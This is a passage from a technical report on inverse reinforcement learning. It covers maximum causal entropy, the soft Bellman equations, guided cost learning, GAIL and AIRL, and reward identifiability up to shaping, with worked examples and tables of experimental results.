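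so one very good outcome can dominate many bad ones. The gamble scores 3.31 by this rule. Raising the possible loss from 4 to 400 leaves the prediction at 91%, though the expected payoff falls to −198.

The same error distorts the inferred reward. Suppose a demonstrator whose true weight on money is 1 takes the gamble 27% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.73. Fitting the trajectory model to that average gives a weight of 0.029, which suggests that she hardly cares about money. The fitted model matches her average payoff by predicting that she gambles 49% of the time and wins 56% of those gambles. Its predicted gambling rate is at least 49% whatever the weight on money.

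### Causal entropy

The remedy is to measure only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The *causal entropy* of a policy is

$$H_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), "causal" means that the probability of each action depends only on what has already happened. A gambler, for example, must bet before seeing how the coin lands.

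To see how causal entropy relates to the entropy of whole trajectories, take $\gamma = 1$. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the agent's choices and the transitions. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and averaging gives the chain rule for entropy:

$$H(\tau) = H(s_0) + \underbrace{\sum_t H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}_{\text{transition entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_t H(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}}.$$

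Transition entropy is zero when the dynamics are deterministic. In the example, each gamble has a transition entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so maximising trajectory entropy rewards the agent for gambling merely because the result is uncertain. A policy that maximised expected payoff plus trajectory entropy would gamble 42% of the time instead of 27%.

That bonus does not account for the full 91%. The rest arises because the trajectory model can change the odds themselves, as a later derivation by Snoswell and colleagues makes clear. They describe the 2008 argument for random dynamics as heuristic and offer a rigorous one. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated features, they show, the model is the one closest to the dynamics, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

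$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}, \qquad q(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

But "all distributions" includes those that change the transition probabilities, such as one in which a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten. If we allow only distributions that keep the true transition probabilities, these cancel between $p$ and $q$, leaving $D = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)]$, which is minus the causal entropy. The two models therefore optimise the same quantity, and differ only in whether the transition probabilities are fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same correction for planning methods, where leaving these probabilities free amounts to assuming that the agent can influence the dynamics.

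### Deriving the soft Bellman equations

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, posed the problem in this form. Given the dynamics, find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; H_c(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \hat\mu, \qquad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1 \text{ for every } s,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average discounted feature total in the demonstrations. They also proved a guarantee about prediction. Suppose an adversary may pick any demonstrator whose feature expectations equal $\hat\mu$, and a forecaster must predict each action from past events alone. The maximum causal entropy policy gives the forecaster the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss. The older model has no such guarantee under random dynamics.

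Attaching a multiplier vector $\theta$ to the feature constraint gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\theta^\top\phi(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big] - \theta^\top\hat\mu.$$

For a fixed $\theta$ the last term is constant. The best policy therefore maximises an ordinary return, with reward $r = \theta^\top\phi$, plus a bonus for randomising. We can find this policy by working backwards from the last step.

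At the last step, write $Q(s,a) = r(s,a)$ and let $q_a$ be the probability of action $a$. The task is to maximise $\sum_a q_a(Q(s,a) - \log q_a)$ with the probabilities adding up to 1. If $\eta$ is the multiplier for that constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) - \log q_a - 1 - \eta = 0,$$

so $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$. Define $V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a))$. Then $\log q_a = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which makes every bracket $Q(s,a) - \log q_a$ equal to $V(s)$. The maximum is therefore $V(s)$ too.

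One step earlier, an action brings its own reward now and $\gamma V(s')$ later, averaged over the possible next states. With that sum as the new $Q$, the choice among actions is the same problem again. Repeating the argument back to the start gives the *soft Bellman equations* and the policy:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$
$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)),$$
$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s)).$$

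These equations replace the $\max_a Q(s,a)$ in the ordinary Bellman equation, which describes an optimal policy, with the log of a sum of exponentials. The soft value exceeds that maximum by at most the log of the number of actions. For the safe action and the gamble, $V = \log(e^1 + e^0) = 1.31$, of which 0.73 is expected payoff and 0.58 is entropy. An action's *soft advantage*, $Q - V$, equals the log of its probability. Economists derive the same equations from a model with random shocks to preferences, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the equivalence.

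If a task ends after a fixed number of steps, $Q$, $V$ and $\pi$ can differ from step to step. If it has no fixed end, the usual method is to start from any guess and apply the equations repeatedly until the values settle. Kang shows that each sweep multiplies the largest error in $Q$ by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma < 1$ there is exactly one solution, and loops cannot make the values infinite. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 690 sweeps are enough to reduce the error by a factor of 1,000.

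Recent work applies the principle to *mean-field games*, which model very large populations by assuming each agent responds to the population as a whole. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) combines discounted causal entropy with a flexible, non-linear class of rewards. The 2026 paper on average rewards replaces the discounted total with a long-run average per step.

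### The backward-forward algorithm

For a task of $T$ steps, fitting the reward goes as follows.

1. Compute $\hat\mu$ from the demonstrations and choose starting weights, such as $\theta = 0$.

2. Run the backward pass. Set $V_T(s) = 0$ for every state. For $t = T-1$ down to $0$, compute $Q_t$ from $V_{t+1}$, then $V_t$ and $\pi_t$ from $Q_t$, using the soft Bellman equations.

3. Run the forward pass. Let $D_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$. For each later step, compute the probability of being in each state:
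$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

4. Add up the features that the model predicts:
$$\mu_\theta = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,\phi(s,a).$$

5. Take a gradient step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha(\hat\mu - \mu_\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.

6. Return to step 2 until the gap between $\hat\mu$ and $\mu_\theta$ is small enough.

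In the gambling example, the model with $\theta = 0$ predicts an average payoff of 0.50, but the demonstrator averages 0.73, so fitting raises the weight on money until it settles at its true value of 1. The problem is again convex when the reward is linear in the features, because for any fixed policy, $\mathcal{L}$ is a straight-line function of $\theta$, and the maximum of many straight-line functions is convex.

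The reward can again be a neural network, but Gleave and Toyer point out that the fit then maximises likelihood without the maximum-entropy justification.

### Luck in the demonstrations

Random outcomes also affect $\hat\mu$, and in a small sample they can leave the fit with no finite solution. Suppose the demonstrator makes 100 choices, gambles 27 times and wins 17 of the gambles. The chance of winning at least that many is about 12%. Her average payoff is then $0.73 + 4 \times (17 - 10)/100 = 1.01$. The causal model uses the true odds, so it cannot average more than 1 even if it never gambles. Because it cannot match 1.01, the weight on money grows without limit during fitting.

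The remedy is to use her recorded choices but take the outcome probabilities from the known dynamics. She chose the safe action 73 times and the gamble 27 times, and their expected payoffs are 1 and 0, so the corrected average payoff is 0.73 and the weight is $\log(73/27) = 0.99$. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) note that the feature targets are achievable when both sides of the constraint use the given dynamics. In longer tasks, maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions, $\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, has a similar effect because it scores each choice regardless of its outcome.

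### Tests on simulated agents

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared the two models on a game in which three agents chase or avoid one another on a four-by-four grid. An attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. For each of six settings, they trained both models on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested them on one more. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. The simulated agents planned optimally over randomly chosen time horizons, so the data did not come from the causal model. Still, the test was small, and the dynamics were known exactly.

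The principle also applies to agents who see only part of the situation. In another simulation, a mechanic repaired a car without knowing which component had failed. The model conditioned each action on the test results seen so far. Even with a tenth of the training data, it predicted the mechanic's next step better than a table of past frequencies did.

### Cost and requirements

At each time step, the backward pass sums over every next state for every state and action. Rawat and Rust put this at order $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,000 states, four actions and 100 steps, that is about 400 million operations. The forward pass takes about as many, and the algorithm repeats both passes for every gradient step. Both passes take far fewer operations if each action can lead to only a few states. On the Pittsburgh road map, for example,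 a sweep visits only the 900,000 transitions that exist.

Like the trajectory model, the algorithm needs known dynamics and a list of all the states. With enough recordings, an analyst can estimate the transition probabilities first and then treat them as known. Listing the states is harder when they are continuous. The state of a robot arm with seven joints consists of seven angles and seven speeds, so allowing just ten values for each gives $10^{14}$ states.

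The soft Bellman equations have a closed-form solution for continuous states if the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and the reward is quadratic. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey used this solution to learn a cost function for a simulated hovering helicopter from five imperfect flights of 100 steps each. The controller they optimised for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations when measured by the true cost. Other problems with many continuous variables need methods that work from sampled behaviour, such as adversarial IRL.

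### When the simpler model is good enough

The trajectory and causal models are the same when the dynamics are deterministic. Each action then has only one next state, so it makes no difference whether a model averages $V$ or $\exp(V)$ over next states. This applies to the Pittsburgh study, which treated the road network as deterministic.

With random dynamics, the trajectory model overestimates an action's value by about half the variance of the next state's soft value, provided that variance is small. Suppose a level crossing has a one-in-ten chance of adding three minutes to a trip, and each minute lowers the return by 0.482, the weight fitted earlier. The expected loss is 0.145, but the trajectory model gives a loss of 0.080. This makes the odds of choosing that road about 7% too high, though flaws in the data may well cause larger errors.

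Even rare random outcomes can matter. The trajectory model values a 1% chance of gaining 10 at 5.4 instead of its expected value of 0.1, but it counts a 1% chance of losing 10 as a loss of only 0.01. The size and direction of the possible outcomes therefore matter more than how often they happen. Randomness that shifts the return in the same way whatever the agent does cancels out when actions are compared.

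Some people do favour long shots, and the trajectory model may happen to fit them better. If an agent gambled 91% of the time, a causal model with payoff as its only feature would give money a weight of −2.3, as if the agent disliked it. This is a reason to add a feature, such as the number of gambles taken, rather than to use a model that assumes the agent controls the coin.

When the dynamics are known and the states can be listed, the causal model is the better default, since the trajectory formula also needs a backward and a forward pass. The trajectory formula is more useful when the dynamics are unknown but close to deterministic. Gleave and Toyer note that its simple form makes it easier to approximate from sampled trajectories.

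## Learning the reward with a discriminator: adversarial IRL

The algorithms described so far need a list of all states and the probability of every transition. A robot learning to pour almonds from one cup into another has neither, but it can try a movement and record what happens. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) learns a reward from demonstrations and such trials. It builds on a method that estimates the normalising constant $Z$ by sampling, and on a proof that training a classifier can also estimate $Z$.

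### Estimating the normalising constant by sampling

Write $R_\theta(\tau)$ for the return of a trajectory under the current reward. In the trajectory model, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is their average return minus $\log Z$. The recordings supply the average return, but $Z$ is a sum over every possible trajectory. *Importance sampling* estimates such a sum from random draws. If we can draw trajectories from a distribution $q$ and compute their probabilities, then

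$$Z = \sum_\tau \exp(R_\theta(\tau)) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q(\tau)$ corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on $q$. For the driver who took routes A, B and C on 60%, 30% and 10% of trips, the fitted weights give $Z = 0.0134$. If the sampler draws the routes in those same proportions, every term in the average equals $Z$, so a single draw is enough. If it instead draws route A 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C, 100 draws have a 37% chance of missing A altogether. When they do, the estimate is typically about 0.0054, or 40% of the true value. A good sampler therefore has to favour trajectories with high returns, which is difficult when the reward is still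 unknown.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improved the sampler and the reward together. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Run the current controller a few times and add the new trajectories to the collection.

2. Adjust the reward, using the gradient
$$\nabla\ell(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla R_\theta(\tau_i) - \frac{\sum_j w_j \nabla R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)},$$
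where $i$ runs over the demonstrations and $j$ over the samples.

3. Adjust the controller towards higher returns under the new reward, with a bonus for entropy and a limit on how far it may change at once.

The gradient is still demonstrated minus predicted, but weighted samples now replace the sum over all trajectories. The transition probabilities don't have to be known, because they appear in both the model's probability of a trajectory and the sampler's, and so cancel in the weights. The method still uses the trajectory model, so it has the same errors when actions have uncertain results.

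If the samples never resemble the demonstrations, a neural network can raise the demonstrations' returns without raising the estimate of $Z$, and the objective can grow without limit. This happened often enough that Finn and colleagues added the demonstrations to the samples. They also penalised rewards whose slope changed abruptly along a trajectory, and favoured rewards that rose steadily during a demonstration.

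The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a research robot with torque-controlled arms. People guided the arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. The researchers' hand-written cost function for this task had produced a movement fast enough to crack a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time after 90 sampled trials, whereas an earlier method with a fixed sampler never did. The learned reward also worked when they used it to train new controllers for other positions in the rack.

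Results were different for pouring almonds, where the controller trained alongside the reward succeeded in 84.7% of attempts, averaged over two positions of the target cup. When the researchers trained a new controller on the same learned reward, success fell to 34%. They concluded that the reward explained the demonstrations only locally, and recommended keeping the controller and discarding the reward on tasks this hard. That is reasonable for getting the task done, but it doesn't help someone trying to infer the demonstrator's intent.

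### The same calculation as a classifier

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two models with opposed training objectives. A *generator* produces samples, such as images, and a *discriminator* estimates the probability that a sample is real. Training makes the discriminator more accurate and moves the generator towards samples that the discriminator rates as real. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the best possible discriminator is

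$$D^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{p(\tau) + q(\tau)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the real data and $q$ is the generator's. If a trajectory is three times as common among the demonstrations as among the samples, then $D^* = 3/4$.

Most GANs cannot compute $q$, so their discriminator network has to learn the whole ratio. A policy is different, because it states the probability of each action. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, therefore put the known $q$ into the formula and used the maximum-entropy model for $p$:

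$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R_\theta(\tau)) + q(\tau)}.$$

"A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models" proves that training this GAN is equivalent to guided cost learning. The value of $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate computed from an equal mixture of demonstrations and generator samples. At that value, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient from maximum-entropy IRL. The generator's loss is a constant minus the sum of its expected return and entropy. In practice, $\log Z$ is a single learned parameter of the discriminator.

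Since the policy's probabilities are available, one could also fit the policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. The drawback, according to Finn and colleagues, is that when a model is too simple to represent all the data, maximum likelihood spreads it over everything the demonstrator did and the gaps in between. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a simple policy fitted this way may steer into the middle. Adversarial training tends to settle on one side, so the behaviour is less varied but more plausible.

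### GAIL: matching behaviour without a reward

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses an ordinary discriminator and does not recover a reward. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Ho and Ermon proved that fitting an unrestricted reward by maximum causal entropy, and then training a policy on that reward, yields a policy with the demonstrator's occupancy measure. GAIL therefore trains the policy to match that occupancy measure directly, without fitting a reward first.

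GAIL trains a discriminator $D$ to distinguish state-action pairs in the demonstrations, labelled 1, from those in the learner's samples, labelled 0 (the original paper reverses the labels). The policy's reward for a step is $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, which is high when the step looks like a demonstration. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy with *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), an RL method that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

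Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 steps each from agents trained by RL. On the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm.

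The discriminator is of little use as a reward after training. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, their data have the same distribution, and the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Every action in every state then earns $-\log\tfrac12 \approx 0.69$, so a new agent has no reason to prefer any action. A discriminator from earlier in training does distinguish between actions, but its outputs reflect how the demonstrator differed from a half-trained policy.

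### Building the AIRL discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two approaches. They kept GAIL's single steps, because they found that a discriminator on whole trajectories overfits and gives noisy estimates. From the trajectory version they kept the idea of putting the policy's own probabilities into the formula:

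$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $f$ is a learned function, usually a neural network. Training changes only $f$ when it updates the discriminator. The loop is short:

1. Collect trajectories by running $\pi$.

2. Train $D$ by logistic regression to separate the demonstrations (labelled 1) from those trajectories (labelled 0).

3. Give each step the reward $\hat r = \log D - \log(1 - D)$.

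4. Improve $\pi$ on that reward with any RL method, then return to step 1.

The form of $\hat r$ follows from the discriminator. Since $1 - D = \pi/(\exp(f) + \pi)$, the denominators cancel:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\pi(a \mid s)} = f(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s).$$

Adding this up along a trajectory gives the return under $f$ plus the policy's causal entropy. Training the policy therefore means solving the problem from the previous section with $f$ as the reward, and for a fixed $f$ the soft Bellman equations give the best policy.

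The extra term also lowers the reward for actions the policy takes too often. Suppose $f = \log 0.62$ for some action. If the policy takes the action half the time, then $D = 0.55$ and the reward is $+0.22$. If the policy takes it 80% of the time, $D$ falls to 0.44 and the reward is $-0.25$. The reward is zero when the policy takes the action 62% of the time.

The same arithmetic shows where $f$ ends up. If training succeeds, $\pi$ equals the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ and $D$ is one half everywhere, just as in GAIL. But here $D = \tfrac12$ means that $\exp(f) = \pi_E$, so

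$$f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which is the soft advantage. The discriminator is as uninformative as GAIL's, but $f$ is not, because it had to cancel the policy's probabilities to get there.

The update to $f$ also resembles the maximum-entropy gradient. A demonstrated step pushes $f$ up with strength $1 - D$ and a sampled step pushes it down with strength $D$. When $D$ is one half everywhere, the total is half the difference between the demonstrated and sampled averages of $\nabla f$. Gleave and Toyer prove that the update matches maximum-entropy IRL for deterministic tasks without discounting if $f$ is already a soft advantage and $\pi$ is the best policy for it. This condition is not guaranteed to hold during training, so the result makes AIRL plausible but does not prove that it converges.

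Classifying single steps instead of whole trajectories is also an approximation. As Kang explains, an exact classifier for single steps would have to account for how often the demonstrator and the policy each reach the state. As long as the policy still visits different states from the demonstrator, $f$ can reflect that difference as well as any preference between actions.

A soft advantage is an awkward reward to carry to a new setting. It scores an action by its immediate reward and by where the action used to lead, without separating the two. Making $f$ depend on the state alone would not help, because it could then no longer represent $\log\pi_E$, which differs between actions. Fu and colleagues instead split $f$ into two learned functions:

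$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping, so they can change the scores of actions without changing the best behaviour. The hope is that $h$ absorbs everything to do with future consequences and leaves the reward in $g$. With deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, the soft advantage is

$$Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

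which has exactly this form, with $g = r$ and $h = V$. After training, one keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

### Two buttons

A small example shows why $g$ should not depend on the action. An agent is in state 0 or state 1. Each step in state 0 earns a reward of 0, each step in state 1 earns 1, and $\gamma = 0.5$. There are two buttons, "stay" and "switch", which do what their names suggest. The soft Bellman equations are

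$$V(0) = \log\!\big(e^{V(0)/2} + e^{V(1)/2}\big), \qquad V(1) = 1 + V(0).$$

The solution is $V(0) = 2\log(1 + e^{0.5}) = 1.948$ and $V(1) = 2.948$. After discounting, ending up in state 1 is worth half a unit more than ending up in state 0, so from either state the demonstrator moves to state 1 (or stays there) with probability $e^{0.5}/(1 + e^{0.5}) = 0.62$.

| State | Button | Leads to | Probability | $\log\pi_E$ | Leads to after the swap |
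|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 0 | 0.38 | −0.974 | 1 |
| 0 | switch | 1 | 0.62 | −0.474 | 0 |
| 1 | stay | 1 | 0.62 | −0.474 | 0 |
| 1 | switch | 0 | 0.38 | −0.974 | 1 |

Suppose first that $g$ may depend on both state and action. Then $g = \log\pi_E$ with $h = 0$ fits the demonstrations perfectly, and training may well converge to this solution. Suppose someone then rewires the buttons so that "stay" changes the state and "switch" leaves it alone, and a new agent trains on $g$ in the rewired world.

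With $\log\pi_E$ as the reward, a soft value of zero in every state solves the soft Bellman equations whatever the buttons do, because $\sum_a \exp(\log\pi_E(a \mid s)) = 1$. The new agent therefore presses each button exactly as often as the demonstrator did, so the learned reward gives no improvement over copying the policy. The agent goes to state 0 with probability 0.62 and averages a true reward of 0.38 per step instead of 0.62. An agent trained without the entropy bonus would do worse still, because it would always press the likelier button and stay in state 0.

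The true reward, with $h = V$, fits the demonstrations equally well, and so does any reward in between. If $h = kV$ with $0 \le k \le 1$, the matching $g$ leads the new agent to state 1 with log odds of $k - 0.5$. The agent behaves as intended at $k = 1$, does the reverse at $k = 0$, and is indifferent at $k = 0.5$. The discriminator's loss is the same for every $k$, so the training curve doesn't show which reward was learned.

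Now let $g$ depend only on the state. In state 0, the two buttons have values of $f$ that differ by 0.5. Since $g(0)$ and $h(0)$ are common to both, the difference must come from the next state: $0.5\,(h(1) - h(0)) = 0.5$, so $h(1) - h(0) = 1$. Subtracting the equation for staying in state 0 from the equation for moving from 1 to 0 gives

$$g(1) - g(0) = h(1) - h(0) = 1.$$

So $g$ recovers the rewards 0 and 1, up to the same constant added to both. Adding $c$ to every reward raises every soft value by $c/(1-\gamma) = 2c$ and does not change the agent's choices. After the swap, an agent trained on this $g$ presses the opposite buttons and goes to state 1 with probability 0.62, as the demonstrator presumably would.

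The example works because the true reward depends only on the state, the buttons are reliable, and both states can be reached from either one. The next section covers the exact conditions, which are stricter than they look.

### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues ran the first tests of AIRL on simulated problems. All the demonstrators were artificial agents trained on the true reward, which the researchers then hid from AIRL. These agents therefore fit the method's assumption of near-optimal choice far better than a human driver would.

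The simplest test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. Acting in one state earned a reward of 1, and acting in any other earned 0. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. With a reward on state and action, it recovered a shaped advantage instead. New agents trained on the state-only reward under newly drawn transition probabilities behaved optimally, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing at random.

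In a second test, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. During training the only way round a wall was on the left, and at test time it was on the right. AIRL with a state-only reward was the only method that reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on both state and action encouraged the old route, which was now blocked, and a policy copied with GAIL also headed that way.

The hardest test changed the agent's body. The demonstrations showed a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. For the test, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it could no longer run that way. A new agent trained on the state-only AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a movement absent from the demonstrations. It averaged 130.3 on the true reward over five runs. None of the alternatives moved forwards. The policy copied with GAIL scored −58.8,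 and agents trained on rewards learned with the trajectory discriminator scored about −44.

An agent trained directly on the true reward scored 315.5. The learned reward captured the direction that mattered, but the agent trained on it reached only about 41% of that score. This is good evidence that a learned reward can remain useful after a large change in dynamics, even when a copied policy does not. However, the evidence comes from one body, one kind of damage and the simple goal of moving forwards.

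Another experiment compared the methods on imitation alone, with 50 demonstrations per task and no change between training and testing. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, reward on state and action | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
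| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

GAIL and ordinary AIRL performed similarly, each doing better on two of the four tasks. Learning a reward therefore reduced imitation quality very little, contrary to a common belief at the time that going through a reward was inefficient. The trajectory discriminator did badly on every task except the pendulum, although in theory it solves the same problem.

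The state-only version transferred, but its imitation score on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was less than half that of the unrestricted version. Someone choosing between them on imitation scores alone would pick the unrestricted version, whose reward failed in the maze and on the damaged ant.

### Practical costs and newer methods

AIRL's largest practical burden is the amount of interaction it needs with the environment. Every policy update requires new trials, which took 10,000 time steps per update on the ant task. At 20 actions a second, the rate guided cost learning used on a simulated arm, one update would take a real robot more than eight minutes. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as much interaction as training the demonstrators on the true reward had taken, and AIRL's training loop has the same structure. Guided cost learning needed far fewer trials, but its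 method for improving the controller relies on a linear approximation of the dynamics around the current movement.

The policy must also output the probability of each action it takes. This is easy for most neural-network policies, including a language model generating its next word, but the requirement rules out planners and controllers that output only a single action.

The reward can deteriorate late in training. By then all the fresh samples come from a competent policy, so nothing in them shows that falling over is bad, and the discriminator can lose the scores that once steered the policy away from it. A new agent starts out incompetent and needs those scores. Fu and colleagues therefore kept samples from the previous 20 iterations as further examples of what the demonstrator did not do, though they describe this as only a partial remedy. They chose the other settings by grid search,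 so a realistic budget has to cover many training runs. A list of such training faults and their symptoms appears later in the report.

Recent work questions whether learning the reward requires the adversarial loop. Kang points out that the fully trained $f$ is the log of the demonstrator's choice probabilities. Ordinary supervised learning on the recorded actions estimates the same quantity without trials in the environment. AIRL adds the split into $g$ and $h$, and a policy that is less prone to drift than a behaviourally cloned one because it was trained in the environment.

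Economists obtain the split in another way. They assume that the reward of one action, the *anchor*, is known in every state. In the button example, suppose we know that staying earns 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. The soft Bellman equations then give each soft value directly from the logged choices:

$$V(0) = 0 + 0.5\,V(0) + 0.974, \qquad V(1) = 1 + 0.5\,V(1) + 0.474.$$

The solutions are 1.948 and 2.948, as before. The reward for "switch" in state 0 is then $-0.474 + 1.948 - 0.5 \times 2.948 = 0$, which is also correct. This method needs no discriminator and no practice, and it works for rewards that depend on the action.

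The result depends on what we assume about the anchor. A common shortcut is to set its reward to zero everywhere. If we do that here, the same calculation gives a reward of 1 for switching out of state 0 and −1 for switching out of state 1. These rewards reproduce the demonstrations exactly, but after the swap, an agent trained on them goes to state 0 with probability 0.82, which is worse than a copied policy.

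For large problems, Kang presents an estimator developed with Yoganarasimhan and others in 2025. It fits a soft value function $Q$ to a fixed log of behaviour by maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions while penalising violations of the soft Bellman equation at the anchor action.

The penalty is biased when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads equally often to states with soft values 0 and 2, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The correct contribution to $Q$ is 0.5, but any single recorded outcome gives an estimate of 0 or 1. Even a perfect $Q$ therefore has an average squared error of 0.25, and simply minimising this error would distort the values by pulling those of the next states closer together. The 2025 method adds a correction for this bias, which turns the fit into a minimax problem where training alternates between two sets of gradient steps. This makes training somewhat delicate,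 as in adversarial training, but neither set of steps requires running a policy.

Kang also covers two earlier methods that don't use a discriminator. IQ-Learn, from 2021, learns a single function $Q$ and derives both the policy and the reward from it. The other, from 2023, is an offline maximum-likelihood method. Methods of this kind are the practical option when only a log of behaviour is available, such as a hospital's treatment records, because AIRL would need to try out treatments of its own. AIRL remains attractive when a good simulator is available, no action has a known reward, and the goal plausibly depends on the state alone.

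## Which rewards the demonstrations cannot tell apart

With unlimited recordings of one demonstrator, an analyst could learn her policy and the dynamics exactly by counting how often she takes each action in each state and where it leads. *Identification* is the question of what the policy and dynamics imply about her reward, regardless of the fitting method. Under the soft choice rule, they determine her reward up to exactly one free number per state.

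### The shaping theorem and its converse

Take a reward $r$ with soft values $Q$ and $V$, choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, and shape the reward:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

To see that behaviour stays the same, try $Q' = Q - \Phi$. Subtracting one number from every action's value subtracts it from the log of the summed exponentials too, so $V' = V - \Phi$. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for $r'$ is then

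$$r + \gamma\sum_{s'}P\,\Phi - \Phi + \gamma\sum_{s'}P\,(V - \Phi) = Q - \Phi = Q'.$$

So $Q'$ solves the equations, and it is the only solution when $\gamma < 1$. The policy depends only on $Q' - V'$, which equals $Q - V$, so every choice probability is unchanged. The 1999 shaping theorem covered only the optimal policy.

The converse is just as short. Since $\log\pi = Q - V$, writing out $Q$ and rearranging gives

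$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Suppose $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the same policy under the same dynamics and discount. Subtracting one reward's equation from the other's cancels $\log\pi$ and leaves a shaping term with $\Phi = V_2 - V_1$, so the two rewards differ only by shaping. Magnac and Thesmar proved this for economists' choice models in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved it for the soft choice rule in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

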